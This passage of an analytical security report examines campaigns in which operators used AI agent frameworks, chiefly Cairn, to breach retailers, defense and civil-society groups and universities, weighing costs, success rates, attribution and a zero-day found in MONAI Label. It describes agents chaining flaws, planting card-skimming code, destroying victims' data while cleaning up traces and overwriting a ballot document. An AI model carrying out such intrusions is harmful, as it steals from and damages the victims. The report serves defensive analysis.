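Dividing the 27 breaches by the 105 operations gives about 26%, but this isn't a reliable success rate for Cairn. The operator had deleted 57 of the operations, so Gambit could examine only 48. Some of the deleted ones may have succeeded without leaving other evidence. On the other hand, the operator also used two other AI programs, which may have been responsible for some of the 27 breaches.

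The attacker stole at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records, all from two companies. The attacker also put card-stealing code on five companies' websites, where it could copy the details of later customers as they paid. Not all the victims were ordinary retailers. The attacker gained some level of access at companies including a Fortune 500 hospitality group, a major US airline and a large industrial distributor, though that access could have been limited to one minor system or extended much further.

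The operator's instructions also told the agent to remove traces of the attack, and in at least one breach this cleanup destroyed the victim's own data. This was probably an accident, since an attacker who wants to keep stealing cards from a shop has little reason to break it. An agent's mistakes can therefore damage a company even when the attacker only wants to steal.

### What the operator and the agents did

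The operator divided the work among three open-source programs. Strix searched websites for weaknesses. Cairn started from some of Strix's reports and tried to turn a weakness into control of a server or an administrator's account. Hermes, a general-purpose agent with a lasting memory, launched the attacks, and the operator used it to direct the campaign and decide what to do with the access gained.

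Strix ran 146 times against 138 hosts between 23 and 31 August. Sela counts 633 hours of scanning in 195 hours of clock time, so on average about three scans ran at once and each took a little over four hours.

Each Cairn operation ran for hours until it succeeded, it ran out of time or the operator stopped it. The workers used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents chose their route as they went, so the methods differed between victims. In one completed operation, they exploited a database flaw in a login form, readable login codes, an upload feature that didn't check file types and overly broad permissions. The agents had to work out how to combine these familiar kinds of weakness. They gained full control of the server and then of a second one that hosted the company's blog.

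Sela calls the campaign "almost entirely unattended", which seems fair for the Cairn stage. But the operator still typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes, in 260 sessions. Most were short prompts that started an attack, set a general next step or told the agent what to do once it was inside. Some concerned details, such as whether the card-stealing code would be noticeable on the page. If each prompt took five minutes, including reading the agent's reply, the total would be about 160 hours, equivalent to a part-time job over seven weeks. It is alarming that one person working those hours could attack hundreds of companies, even if the agents did not run the whole campaign alone.

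### Where the $25 comes from

The operator paid for language models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one account. On 25 August the account showed spending of $7,005.71 over four weeks, about $250 a day. Over the next three weeks, the agent logs recorded about twice as many model calls per day. Sela uses these figures to estimate a total cost of $12,000 to $18,000.

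The estimate is reasonable. If daily spending doubled along with the calls, the total would be about $17,500, close to the top of the range. The total would be at the bottom of the range if the later calls cost about half as much each, which is plausible if the operator had moved more work to cheaper models. At $25 per company, the money would have covered 480 to 720 companies, which fits Sela's description of hundreds of targets.

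The $25 figure comes from the operator's own review of costs, which gives a mean of $25.46 for 101 completed scans. Individual scans cost between $3.13 and $79.31. Together, they cost about $2,570, or between 14% and 21% of Sela's estimated total. The rest went on work that the review doesn't cover.

However, an agent can complete a scan without breaching a retailer or finding anything useful. The $25 average presumably includes such scans, but it excludes those that never finished. Sela doesn't name the program that ran the 101 scans, but he calls Strix a "scanner", so the figure may not include Cairn's work at all. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) describes the figure more accurately than Gambit's own one-line summary, which gives $25 as the cost per compromised retailer.

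Sela's other figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per breach. His range for the total implies that the operator spent between $5,000 and $11,000 in the three weeks after 25 August. If the operator spent the same amount each day, the six days from 10 to 15 September cost between $1,400 and $3,100. That comes to $14 to $30 for each of the 105 operations, and $53 to $116 for each of the 27 breached companies. The cost per breach would be lower if Gambit missed some victims.

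These figures exclude the operator's time, the servers, the effort of setting up three programs to work together, and any cost of turning stolen cards into money. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be only about $500 to $1,200 per breached company, so an attacker could still afford to fail most of the time.

### The October report

Gambit's report prompted a separate study by NorForge, published on 19 October. Snorre Fagerland had read that the retail attacker used programs with web-based control panels. Knowing that people often leave such panels unprotected, he looked for them with search engines for internet-connected machines. Cairn's panels were among the most neglected. Around 2 October, he began finding Cairn panels used for attacks, and he could follow some of the attacks as they happened.

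Snorre grouped the panels by the information they shared. The largest group has 14 panels and more than 1,100 attack operations, all apparently belonging to one Chinese-speaking actor. He has high confidence that this activity is malicious. The targets were mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia, and the attacker seems to have wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems in order to make money from them later.

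The figure of over 100 organizations covers only this actor's reported breaches. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), which appeared on the same day as NorForge's report, describes one hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies. The longer text in Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) adds that the hacker's agents had tried more than 1,200 sites since 25 September. That is about twelve times the number of reported breaches.

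The "over 100 organizations" in Arghire's headline matches the number of breaches, but the article's summary refers to operations that "hit hundreds of organizations". "Hundreds" is too high for the breaches and too low for the attempts, unless "hit" loosely means that agents attacked them.

Arghire's "at least three threat actors" are presumably the Chinese-speaking hacker and two others described in the Claims Journal text. One of those two stole a large amount of credit card data. The other tried to use agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, with no reported success. Neither contributed to the count of over 100 organizations.

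Gambit and NorForge may have been watching the same person. Both describe a Chinese-speaking operator who used DeepSeek models in Cairn to attack online shops for money. The hacker NorForge described started on 25 September, three days after Gambit published its findings and took steps to have the earlier infrastructure shut down. An operator who had just lost a server might well have set up new ones. But plenty of criminals attack online shops, and DeepSeek's models are popular because they're cheap, so the resemblance doesn't prove much. Even if it was the same operator, the two counts cover different dates, and adding them would double-count only the companies that appear in both.

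### How the largest group worked

The attacker described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The tasks follow a fixed pattern, so Snorre believes software created most of them. Before a shop reached Cairn, an automated check confirmed that it had enough visitors and accepted orders, so the attacker had automated the choice of victims as well as the attacks.

More than 1,200 attempts in about three weeks is 50 to 60 a day, while Gambit's operator started fewer than 20 Cairn operations a day in mid-September. Successful operations on NorForge's panels took about 23 hours. If the failures lasted about as long, more than 50 operations must have been running at any time, which may be why the hacker needed 14 panels.

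Some of the work impressed Snorre. Claims Journal describes a case in which agents found no weakness in a large company's main public application, so they looked for related systems. They found a control panel with a subtle flaw in how it processed data and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had taken control of the server. Snorre told Reuters that this was beyond "script kiddies", a term for beginners who run other people's hacking tools without understanding them.

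He sees the campaign as proof that commercially available agents can carry out a complex intrusion from start to finish without human help. The records support this for the steps from receiving a target to gaining access. They contain less information about what came afterwards, when the human in Gambit's case was busiest.

NorForge's cost estimate is lower than Gambit's and less certain, because NorForge could not see how many tokens the agents used, whereas Gambit had an actual account balance. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), NorForge estimated about $5 per operation, including failures, and a success rate of about 10%. Together these give about $50 per breach. The Reuters story's total of roughly $5,000 is consistent with this, but it appears to come from the same estimate, so it is not separate confirmation.

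| | Gambit's operator, 10–15 September | NorForge's largest group, from 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Cairn operations | 105 | More than 1,100 |
| Companies breached | At least 27 | More than 100 |
| Model cost per operation | $14–30 | About $5 |
| Model cost per breached company | $53–116 | About $50 |
| Basis for the cost | Account balance and later model calls | Estimate without token records |

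The costs per breach are surprisingly close, given how different the methods were. Gambit's operator spent more on each operation and apparently succeeded more often, possibly because Strix had found promising weaknesses before Cairn started and Hermes helped afterwards. The costs in the left column include Strix and Hermes, so they overstate what Cairn itself cost.

### What attackers' records can and cannot show

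These records are most valuable for the failed attacks they include. A company that fends off an attack often doesn't notice it, and one that does notice has little reason to publish the details, so evidence from victims is mostly about successful attacks. NorForge could estimate the failure rate, about nine in ten operations, only because the panels also listed failures.

The records also show what the attacker wanted, because a Cairn panel displays the goal in the operator's own words. Without such a record, an investigator who finds an intruder in a shop's network has to infer the purpose from what the intruder did there, and the attempt on the cryptocurrency exchange might never have become public.

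Recorded successes are harder to verify, since there is no flag to confirm them. An agent may have misread a server's response or broken into a defender's decoy. Radar Digital reports that NorForge directly confirmed some of the breaches by finding the attackers' access tools on the affected sites. It also notes that the groups had different standards for a completed operation, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

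The companies' own replies offer another check. Reuters worked out who the victims were from the hacker's Cairn activity, since NorForge had not named them. Their answers appear in full in the Claims Journal text:

- Deere, the farm equipment maker, had taken "necessary remediation actions" and saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information.
- SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, confirmed a hack of a separate website that held only product support information.
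- Cummins, the engine manufacturer, was investigating a possible attack on a website that an outside supplier runs for it.
- Two smaller businesses acknowledged that they had been compromised.

The other companies that Reuters contacted did not reply. Out of more than 100 companies, four acknowledged an incident and one was still investigating. The rest may also have been breached, because companies often avoid discussing a breach. But the three large companies' answers show that "broke into a company" can describe incidents of very different severity. The count treats a breach of a support website with no customer data the same as the theft of several hundred thousand card numbers from a shop.

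Cairn's panels don't show activity outside Cairn. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker took, and the panels would not necessarily show it if the hacker used other tools after gaining access. Gambit could describe more of the damage because it had the attacker's server, which held the stolen data and the Hermes sessions. If it had found only the Cairn panel, it might have reported the break-ins and missed most of the card theft. Operators can also delete records, and the one Gambit investigated deleted those of more than half of the September operations.

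Investigators also have to decide who runs each panel, and Snorre had to exclude those that seemed to belong to professional testers. The largest group ran more than a thousand operations against shops in several countries, which leaves little doubt that it was malicious. Intent is harder to judge for a small panel with a handful of targets, and "likely malicious" is the right level of confidence. The language of the instructions is a clue to who wrote them but doesn't establish where the writer lives or works.

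One actor also dominates NorForge's sample, having run 14 of the roughly 20 malicious panels. The 10% success rate and the 23 hours therefore mostly reflect that actor's habits, choice of models and preference for mid-sized online shops. The attackers on the other panels also seemed to be after money. An operator who runs 14 panels may hardly care about leaving one more unsecured, so an open panel doesn't necessarily indicate a lack of skill.

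Some of that carelessness harms the victims further, because anyone who found the panels could copy the passwords and access keys that agents had collected during the attacks. NorForge ran hundreds of these secrets through an automated checking tool, which classified 11% as valid, according to Radar Digital. NorForge therefore withheld the panels' addresses while it worked with Reuters to warn the affected companies and tried to get the panels taken offline.

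## Attacks on semiconductor, defense and civil society organizations

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), published on 12 November, describes an operator who seems to have wanted information, unlike the attackers in the retail cases, who wanted money. In August and September, this operator, or perhaps a small team, ran 25 Cairn operations against at least 19 organizations and breached 10 of them. According to Mirko Zorz, the operator often started an operation by typing little more than a domain name and a one-line goal.

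### Targets and run times

Seven of the targets belong to the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three work in defense or defense policy, and four work in human rights and civil society. The remaining targets, at least five, probably include a US teachers' union and may include an industry standards body, unless Unit 42 counted it with the semiconductor companies. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) points out that Unit 42 doesn't name any of the organizations. Journalists therefore can't easily ask the victims for their own account, the way Reuters did in the retail case.

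The shortest operations lasted about 20 minutes and the longest more than 50 hours. Cairn stopped when it succeeded or ran out of options, so a short run could mean that the target was easy or that the agents found nothing to attack. The long runs are more striking because most agents in Lin and colleagues' university study gave up far too soon, although run time alone doesn't show how much of the work was useful.

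Unit 42 found that the attempts against 19 organizations all took place within two weeks, and that some ran at the same time. Even if all 25 operations fell in those two weeks and each took 50 hours, they would total 1,250 hours, or fewer than four running at once on average. The actual number was presumably lower, since some operations took only minutes. The campaign was small compared with the one run by NorForge's largest group, which must have had more than 50 operations running at any time. But doing 1,250 hours of work by hand in two weeks would take about 16 people working full-time. This only roughly indicates how much labor the operator saved, because an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's.

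### Why 10 out of 19 isn't a success rate

Ten breached organizations out of 19 targets is about 53%. Unit 42 counted at least 19 targets, so the share would be lower if there were more targets but no more breaches. With 25 targets, for example, it would be 40%. But if Unit 42 missed a target, it may also have missed a breach there, and the true share could be higher than 53%.

The published totals don't show what share of *operations* succeeded. According to EconoTimes, Unit 42 couldn't connect every operation with a target. The attackers also appear to have targeted some organizations more than once.

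If there were exactly 19 targets and each operation had one target, 19 of the 25 operations were first attempts and six were repeats. If each breach came from a single operation, 10 operations succeeded, or 40%. If all six repeats were additional successes at the breached organizations, 16 succeeded, or 64%. Fewer than 10 may have succeeded if the operator got into some organizations without Cairn.

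These figures are hard to compare with the success rate of about 10% that NorForge estimated for attacks on online shops. NorForge counted operations, and its attacker targeted hundreds of shops. The operator Unit 42 described had a much shorter list and, for at least one target, information from inside the organization. Unit 42's sample is also small enough for luck to matter. With two fewer breaches, the share would have been 42%.

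### GLM and DeepSeek

The attackers used GLM 5.2 for 13 operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash for eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro for four. None of the models refused, though Cairn's default instructions may have contributed to that.

Jones (2026), in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*, describes GLM and DeepSeek as open-source models. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, so its developer can't block an attacker by closing an account, as it could if the attacker used the developer's own service.

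The attackers seem to have been comparing the models, since they apparently used V4 Pro to retry some tasks that Flash had failed. This was sensible, given how much the choice of model mattered in Luo and colleagues' tests. Cairn lets the operator switch models easily while keeping the same target and goal.

The campaign is weak evidence of which model was best. V4 Pro got targets that had already proved difficult, which probably lowered its success rate, but the operator may also have given it the findings from Flash's first attempt, which would have raised it. Four operations are too few to separate these effects.

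The repeat attempts narrow the possible number of targets. If all four V4 Pro operations were second attempts, the other 21 operations had at most 21 targets, again assuming one target each. The share of organizations breached would then be between 48% and 53%, so the upper bound may be close to the actual share.

### What the attackers reached

Mirko Zorz describes four of the breaches in some detail:

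| Organization | Type of weakness | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Industry standards body | Weak passwords, unprotected cloud storage and faulty login checks | Dozens of working logins, the ability to change a live ballot document, and access to customers' accounts with control over meetings and votes |
| US teachers' union | Faulty checks during account creation | Logged access to more than 1 million member records, about 31,000 other contacts and staff password hashes |
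| Semiconductor company | Weak password | New administrator accounts and a lasting access token on a production system |
| Defense-policy program | Open registration | About 500 user records, some with US military or government email addresses |

The teachers' union has by far the largest number, but that figure comes from Cairn's logs, which have the same limits as other attackers' records, such as those that Snorre studied. EconoTimes adds that Unit 42 didn't establish that the attackers copied every record they accessed. An agent might open a member database, see that it holds a million entries and report access to all of them after reading only a few. That would still be a serious breach, but the consequences for the members would be different. The password hashes, which are scrambled forms of passwords, are a separate danger because attackers can often recover weak passwords from them.

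At the standards body, the attackers also overwrote a document for a live vote on a standard. Competing companies often vote on such standards, so an attacker who can alter ballot documents or control voting functions could in principle influence an industry's technical rules. There is no evidence that this happened. Overwriting a live document is strange for a spy because it risks detection, and the agents may only have been checking whether they could write to the storage. In the retail campaign, agents also destroyed a victim's data, probably by accident, so an operator who wants to stay hidden has reason to worry about what the agents will do.

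The semiconductor breach could be the most serious of the four, even though it didn't involve a large number of records. The access token and the new administrator accounts gave the attackers a way to return. An access token lets a program log in without a password, and it may keep working after the company has changed the password that the attackers guessed. The attackers took only 500 records from the defense-policy program, but a list of people who take part in such a program would help an intelligence service decide whom to target next.

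Unit 42 described only these four of the 10 breaches and presumably chose some of the more notable ones, so the other six may have been less severe.

### What people prepared and what the agents did

Unit 42 writes that the attackers used Cairn to "autonomously breach" their targets. That fairly describes many individual operations. Once an operation started, the agents looked for weaknesses, decided what to try and recorded the results, apparently with little help. But people chose the targets and set the goals. According to EconoTimes, they also sometimes supplied earlier research and could step in during an operation.

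The attackers ran their modified copy of Cairn, which included an added pack of attack skills, on a server in Hong Kong. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with small helper programs, that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Because of this addition, the 10 breaches don't show what the public version would have achieved against the same organizations. The skills may have been essential, or they may have added little to what the models could already do. Measuring their effect would require running both versions against the same targets.

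The modified copy may have worked differently in other ways too. Mirko Zorz describes a model that picks and carries out one action at a time, rather than several workers exploring in parallel. Zorz may be simplifying, or the attackers may have run Cairn with a single worker. If they used a single worker, the campaign provides evidence about the shared record of Facts but very little about how well the agents coordinate.

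For one target, a supplier of semiconductor equipment, the operator started by giving Cairn details of the company's remote-access systems, including shared passwords for several sites. Someone must have collected this information beforehand, perhaps in an earlier breach or by using other AI agents, and the operator may have bought it. Cairn's agents therefore didn't have to find a way in from scratch, and if the operation succeeded, it was largely because someone had already obtained the passwords.

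It would be useful to know how many of the 10 breaches involved this kind of preparation. An operator who can start with only a domain name can add another target in a minute, while one who needs stolen passwords must first do, or pay for, a lot of work on each target. Zorz's description suggests that attackers commonly started with only a domain name. But they may have prepared most carefully for the targets they cared about most, so a count of well-prepared attacks could understate how much preparation mattered to them.

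### CL-STA-1238

Unit 42 tracks the activity as CL-STA-1238. CL stands for cluster, a set of related activity that analysts haven't yet assigned to a known group, and STA means they suspect a state motive. Unit 42 has "moderate confidence" that the campaign is China-nexus intelligence collection. That assessment covers both whose interests the operator serves and whether the operator wanted intelligence, and it could be wrong about either one alone.

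EconoTimes lists three grounds for the assessment: the instructions were in Chinese, the models were Chinese, and the choice of targets fits Chinese interests.

The language of the instructions is reasonable evidence about who wrote them, but it doesn't show whether the writer was a spy or a criminal, since the retail attackers also wrote in Chinese and wanted to make money. The choice of models adds very little to this evidence. A Chinese speaker may prefer GLM and DeepSeek anyway, and an attacker from any country might choose them because they're cheap and don't refuse.

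The case that the attacker was collecting intelligence for China therefore depends mostly on the choice of targets. Human rights groups rarely have much that a criminal could sell. A criminal might attack a chip supplier for ransom, but the reported outcomes don't include a ransom demand. This combination of chip suppliers, defense-policy organizations and human rights groups makes much more sense for someone collecting intelligence for China than for someone who wants money.

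The teachers' union is harder to explain, because it has no obvious connection with semiconductors or defense and its member records would be valuable to a criminal. But intelligence services also collect personal data in bulk, and the operator may have included a few organizations for practice or because they looked easy to attack. One odd target out of 19 or more isn't a strong reason to reject the assessment.

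None of this establishes who the operator works for. EconoTimes reports that the evidence didn't confirm Chinese government involvement. A government employee, a contractor or a freelancer hoping to sell the results could have left much the same records. Moderate confidence seems about right for the claim that this was intelligence collection connected to China. A claim that the Chinese state ordered it would need more evidence, such as a link to servers or tools that investigators have already traced to a government unit.

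Unit 42's published wording may not match what its analysts believe. In February, Claims Journal (2026) reported that Palo Alto Networks had chosen not to tie an earlier espionage campaign to China because it feared retaliation against itself or its clients. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that a draft by Unit 42 had made the connection. Shortly before, news had emerged that Chinese authorities had banned software from about 15 US and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto Networks. The company did publish a connection to China in November, but fear of retaliation could still have made its wording more cautious. If commercial pressure had any effect, it probably led the company to understate China's role.

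### Did AI make the attacks more complex?

Unit 42 concludes that autonomous AI increased the volume of exploitation (roughly, the number of attacks) and its coverage (how many organizations and systems the attacks reach), but not its complexity (how difficult the techniques are).

The claim about volume is plausible. One person or a small team attacked 19 organizations in two weeks, sometimes several at once. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told Jones that with automation, attackers "can hit more targets faster". Mirko Zorz similarly says that an operator's working hours used to limit how many targets an attacker could handle at once.

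The campaign doesn't show how many organizations the same operator attacked by hand before using AI, but a before-and-after comparison exists for other attackers. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story from August, reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI. Other factors, such as the size of the groups, may also have changed, but the increase is consistent with Unit 42's conclusion.

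Coverage is harder to measure because the records don't show which systems a human attacker would have skipped. A person with limited time will probably concentrate on an organization's most promising systems and then move on, while an agent can spend two days on the rest, including a neglected registration page or a forgotten storage folder. This could explain the breaches at the standards body and the defense-policy program, but a patient human could have found the same weaknesses.

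Security specialists have known about the types of flaw in this campaign for years. They include weak and default passwords, faulty login checks, exposed cloud services and old, publicly known flaws. Some applications failed to check whether a user was allowed to see a particular record, and others let users give themselves extra privileges. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports much the same in other campaigns, where attackers' agents broke into several kinds of system with standard tools. This isn't independent confirmation, because Unit 42 published that review as well.

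However, the use of simple techniques is weak evidence that the agents couldn't have used difficult ones. Any sensible attacker tries the easy way first, and the agents got into 10 organizations. The unsuccessful operations would be more informative. If the agents tried sophisticated attacks there and failed, that would support Unit 42's view that AI didn't add complexity. Repeating only simple attacks for 50 hours would support that view even more. But if the agents came close with something new, the successful breaches alone would make them look less capable than they are.

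An attack can be complex even when every flaw it exploits is simple. In the retail campaign, agents combined four ordinary weaknesses to take over a server, which required skill that a list of flaw types wouldn't show. CyberScoop describes a separate attack on the Taiwanese government, in which suspected Chinese hackers used open-source models and took more than 2,500 personnel records. According to the Israeli security company Dream, the framework changed its approach during the operation and corrected its own mistakes. This means the agents did more than quickly run a fixed list of known attacks, but it doesn't prove that their techniques were new, because a human attacker would adapt too.

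Some evidence contradicts Unit 42's conclusion more directly, at least as a general statement about AI. The Bloomberg story reports that the state-affiliated groups also used AI to develop advanced malicious software. Eight days after Unit 42 published its findings, Amazon reported a case that *Cairn AI Framework Used in Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation* (Paganini, 2026) describes as agents finding a zero-day without human guidance. Unit 42 was probably right about the attacks it investigated, but its conclusion doesn't hold for every attack with Cairn.

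Whether agents make attacks more complex also depends on the operator. Agents that exploit familiar flaws mostly save an expert time, but they let someone who couldn't exploit those flaws alone carry out more complex attacks, even with old techniques. The modified copy of Cairn suggests that the operator Unit 42 described had some technical skill or knew someone who did. If so, this campaign is a better example of AI saving an experienced attacker time than of AI making a beginner capable.

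## Attacks on universities and the zero-day in medical imaging software

The best evidence that agents running on Cairn can discover a new flaw, not just exploit known ones, comes from another exposed server. On 10 September, Amazon's threat intelligence team found a Cairn control panel that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained the operator's prompts, the settings of each operation and a history of what the agents had done. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, published the findings on 20 November in a blog post. Its title gives the main finding, that the agents "found a zero-day on their own".

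The records show a campaign of about 48 hours that began on 8 September. Amazon found the server just as that period was ending, so its length may reflect the time of discovery rather than how long the operator meant to continue.

The operator gave Cairn a list of internet addresses belonging to universities in East Asia, outside mainland China. The goal each time was some version of "obtain shell access", which means gaining the ability to run commands on the machine.

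### The failed attempts

In one operation, Cairn carried out 148 actions over 16 hours without success. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026), a blog post that quotes Amazon's account, says the target was a database server running Redis. Greig adds that the agents tried Log4Shell, a well-known flaw that became public in 2021. Log4Shell affects Java programs, and Redis isn't written in Java. The agents may have been targeting another program on the same machine, or they may have resorted to well-known flaws because they had no better options left.

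Sixteen hours is a third of the campaign, and a human attacker would probably have moved on much sooner. Without a documented rule for giving up, Cairn is likely to produce long and fruitless operations like this. The operator pays little for them beyond the model's fees, but they increase the risk that the university will notice.

In another operation, the agents spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 username and password combinations. The usernames belonged to about 80 real users, so the agents tried nearly 400 passwords for each. The target was apparently a server with graphics processors, since The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) mentions a failed attempt to guess passwords on one. The agents made about 80 guesses a minute, which is too fast for a language model to have considered each one separately. Password-guessing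 programs have worked at this speed for decades, so AI contributed little here beyond the decision to guess passwords.

Every attempt to log in failed, as Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, points out.

### What took 11 minutes

The agents did much better against a machine running MONAI Label, a free, open-source server that helps people mark up medical images. For example, a radiologist can have an AI model outline a tumor on a scan and then correct the outline. Research groups use the labeled images to train other models. The MONAI project also promotes the software for microscope slides and endoscopy videos. The project's main toolkit, also called MONAI, is a separate program.

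According to Reed, Amazon doesn't name the application, so the match with MONAI Label is an inference. It's a safe one because the maintainers' security advisory credits AWS with reporting the flaw, and the flaw's public record dates the first attacks to September.

The agents had found a path traversal flaw, in which a program fails to keep a user's files inside the folder meant for them, so an attacker can write files elsewhere on the machine. MONAI Label doesn't require a login unless the person who installs it turns that feature on, so the agents didn't need a password.

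The agents took about 11 minutes to go from mapping the application's interface (working out what requests the server accepts) to writing files on the server. In that time, they found the flaw and exploited it for the first time. The figure excludes the time they spent identifying the software beforehand and the time they later needed to take over the machine.

The agents gained full control (root access) in a separate session, in which they used the same flaw again. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports the two steps separately, but some other reports don't. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, describes "achieving root in minutes", and Reed corrects a headline from the news site Dark Reading that put root access within the 11 minutes. Constantin's headline, which says the agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, is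 about right.

At the average pace of the failed 16-hour operation, 11 minutes would allow only one or two actions. Either the agents worked much faster on MONAI Label, or a single recorded action can include a lot of work.

The root access also depended on how the university had set up its server. The flaw lets an attacker write files only where the account running MONAI Label can, so the same attack might achieve less on another installation, as The Hacker News cautions. On this server, the account evidently had full rights, so the agents didn't need a second flaw to take over the machine. A server like this may hold patients' scans, but root access alone doesn't establish that the operator took any.

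### What the operator did

CJ Moses, a chief information security officer at Amazon, says that the agents "planned, executed, and adjusted their approach as they learned". The division of labor in discovering the flaw is fairly clear. The operator supplied the addresses and the goal, and the agents identified the software, decided that it was worth attacking and found the flaw. It is therefore fair to say that they found it "on their own".

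It is less clear who deserves credit for the root access. Someone had to start the later session, and by then the operator could have seen on the control panel that the agents could write files. A short instruction to build on that result would have been a real contribution, even if the agents worked out all the details.

The operator then became more involved in another session, giving the agents a tunnel (a relayed connection) into a second university's network and directing them to attack other machines there. Someone must have gained access to that network first. Amazon believes the operator did so through the same flaw but hasn't confirmed it. This is plausible because the second network also ran MONAI Label and the agents had already discovered the flaw. The operator could also have stolen a password or bought access from another criminal, and only the second university's records are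 likely to show which happened.

Greig writes that the hackers breached "several universities". The evidence supports one breach and a second that is probable.

If Amazon's inference is correct, the agents' discovery was much more useful to the operator than control of one server, because it provided a method that could work on any reachable copy of MONAI Label, with or without Cairn.

Amazon's account depends on the agents' own records, but in this case the maintainers confirmed that the flaw was real. An agent might make up a successful attack, but it's very unlikely to make up one that relies on a real flaw nobody had reported.

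### How sure is it that this was a zero-day?

Amazon's high confidence is based on finding no earlier public trace of the flaw, according to the statement quoted in IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026). This is a good argument for an open-source project, where people usually report bugs and change the code in public, though it would be a weak one for a commercial product whose developers work in private. The fix came only in October, after the attack, and the advisory's credit to AWS also suggests that the maintainers learned of the flaw from Amazon.

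The claim would be weaker if someone else had reported the vulnerability to the maintainers before September. Amazon might not have been able to see such a report, because developers often keep security reports confidential until they have a fix. But the advisory would probably have credited that person too.

If another attacker had used the flaw earlier, it would still have been a zero-day, but Cairn's agents wouldn't have been the first to find it. Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) reproduces the public record, which lists September 2026 as the start of exploitation. That date probably isn't independent evidence, since it matches Amazon's investigation and may well come from it.

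The agents could also have been told about the flaw instead of discovering it. The operator could have described it in a prompt, but Amazon had the prompts and still concluded that the agents found it. An added skill, like those in the modified copy that Unit 42 investigated, could in principle have described it. That would be an odd way to use a valuable secret, since the operator gave the agents a list of addresses and let them spend many hours guessing passwords.

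The language model's training data is a more interesting candidate. Even if no report of this flaw existed, the data may have included reports of similar ones. GCVE's *CVE-2025-58755* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws, records a path traversal flaw in the main MONAI toolkit. NIST's *CVE-2026-21851 Detail*, from the US standards institute, describes another in the same toolkit. There, the developers had written a safe method and used it in similar parts of the code but missed one place. Training on either report might have led the model to check MONAI Label for the same kind of mistake.

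This would make the flaw easier to find, but finding it would still be a discovery. Human researchers often find new flaws by looking for a known mistake in a related program.

### Who was behind the attacks

Amazon has only moderate confidence that the attacker was a China-nexus actor, because the prompts were in Simplified Chinese, the time settings were for China Standard Time, and the targets were probably of strategic interest to China. It names no group and doesn't establish that a government was involved.

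Reed argues that the choice of targets is stronger evidence than language and clock settings, which are easy to fake, but also notes that the strategic interest is Amazon's inference. Fakery seems unlikely here. An attacker might leave a server open on purpose so that investigators find false clues, but this server also exposed a working zero-day, which is a lot to give up for a deception that investigators might never have noticed.

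The language and the clock are therefore probably genuine, but they mostly indicate where the operator comes from or works. As in Unit 42's case, they don't show whether the operator was a spy or a criminal.

The targets are weaker evidence of spying than they were in that case. Universities attract spies because of their research, but they also have powerful computers, which criminals hijack to mine cryptocurrency. At least one of the servers the agents attacked had graphics processors, which are useful for mining. Leaving out mainland China fits an operator who works for Chinese interests, but it also fits a criminal in China who wants to avoid trouble with the local police. The goal "obtain shell access" doesn't show what the operator planned to do next.

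There's a good case that the operator spoke Chinese and a weaker one that they were gathering intelligence. Theft of research data would support the second claim, while signs of cryptocurrency mining or a ransom demand on the breached server would undermine it. Amazon published two of the internet addresses involved, so other investigators can check whether they appear in known criminal or espionage campaigns. Gambit's retail attacker was running Cairn in the same month, but Reed found no source connecting the two operators.

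### From discovery to fix

AWS reported the flaw to the maintainers, and a government partner notified the victims, according to Reed. The later steps are public:

- 19 October: The maintainers add a fix to the source code.
- 18 November: They publish a security advisory.
- 20 November: Amazon publishes its account, and the flaw receives a public entry, CVE-2026-133968, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10.
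- 22 November: The maintainers release version 0.8.6, which includes the fix.
- 23 November: The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds the flaw to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.
- 25 November: The maintainers release version 0.8.8, which closes two more critical flaws.
- 26 November: CISA's deadline for federal agencies to deal with the first flaw.

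The fix became available on 22 November in version 0.8.6, according to the maintainers' release notes, which Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) cites. Ferris (2026), in *Cairn AI agents found a MONAI Label zero-day on their own*, says that the maintainers patched the flaw on 18 November, apparently mistaking the date of their advisory for the date of the fix. The advisory listed no patched version that day and promised the correction in a future release. The Hacker News found the advisory unchanged on 21 November, when the newest version available was still 0.8.5, from 2024.

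The difference of four days matters because most users install releases rather than build the latest source code. Those users had to wait 34 days after the maintainers wrote the fix. During that time anyone could read the fix, and an experienced attacker can often work out the vulnerability from it. For the last four days, anyone could also read an explanation of the vulnerability in the advisory. The maintainers hadn't published a new version since 2024, so they may not have been prepared to publish one quickly.

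Updating may also be inconvenient. Trent notes that version 0.8.6 requires a fairly recent version of Python, the programming language MONAI Label uses, so a laboratory with an older setup may have to change other software too. An update doesn't remove an attacker who already has access to the system.

CISA's three-day deadline applies only to US federal civilian agencies, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026). Universities, including the targets in East Asia, do not have to meet it.

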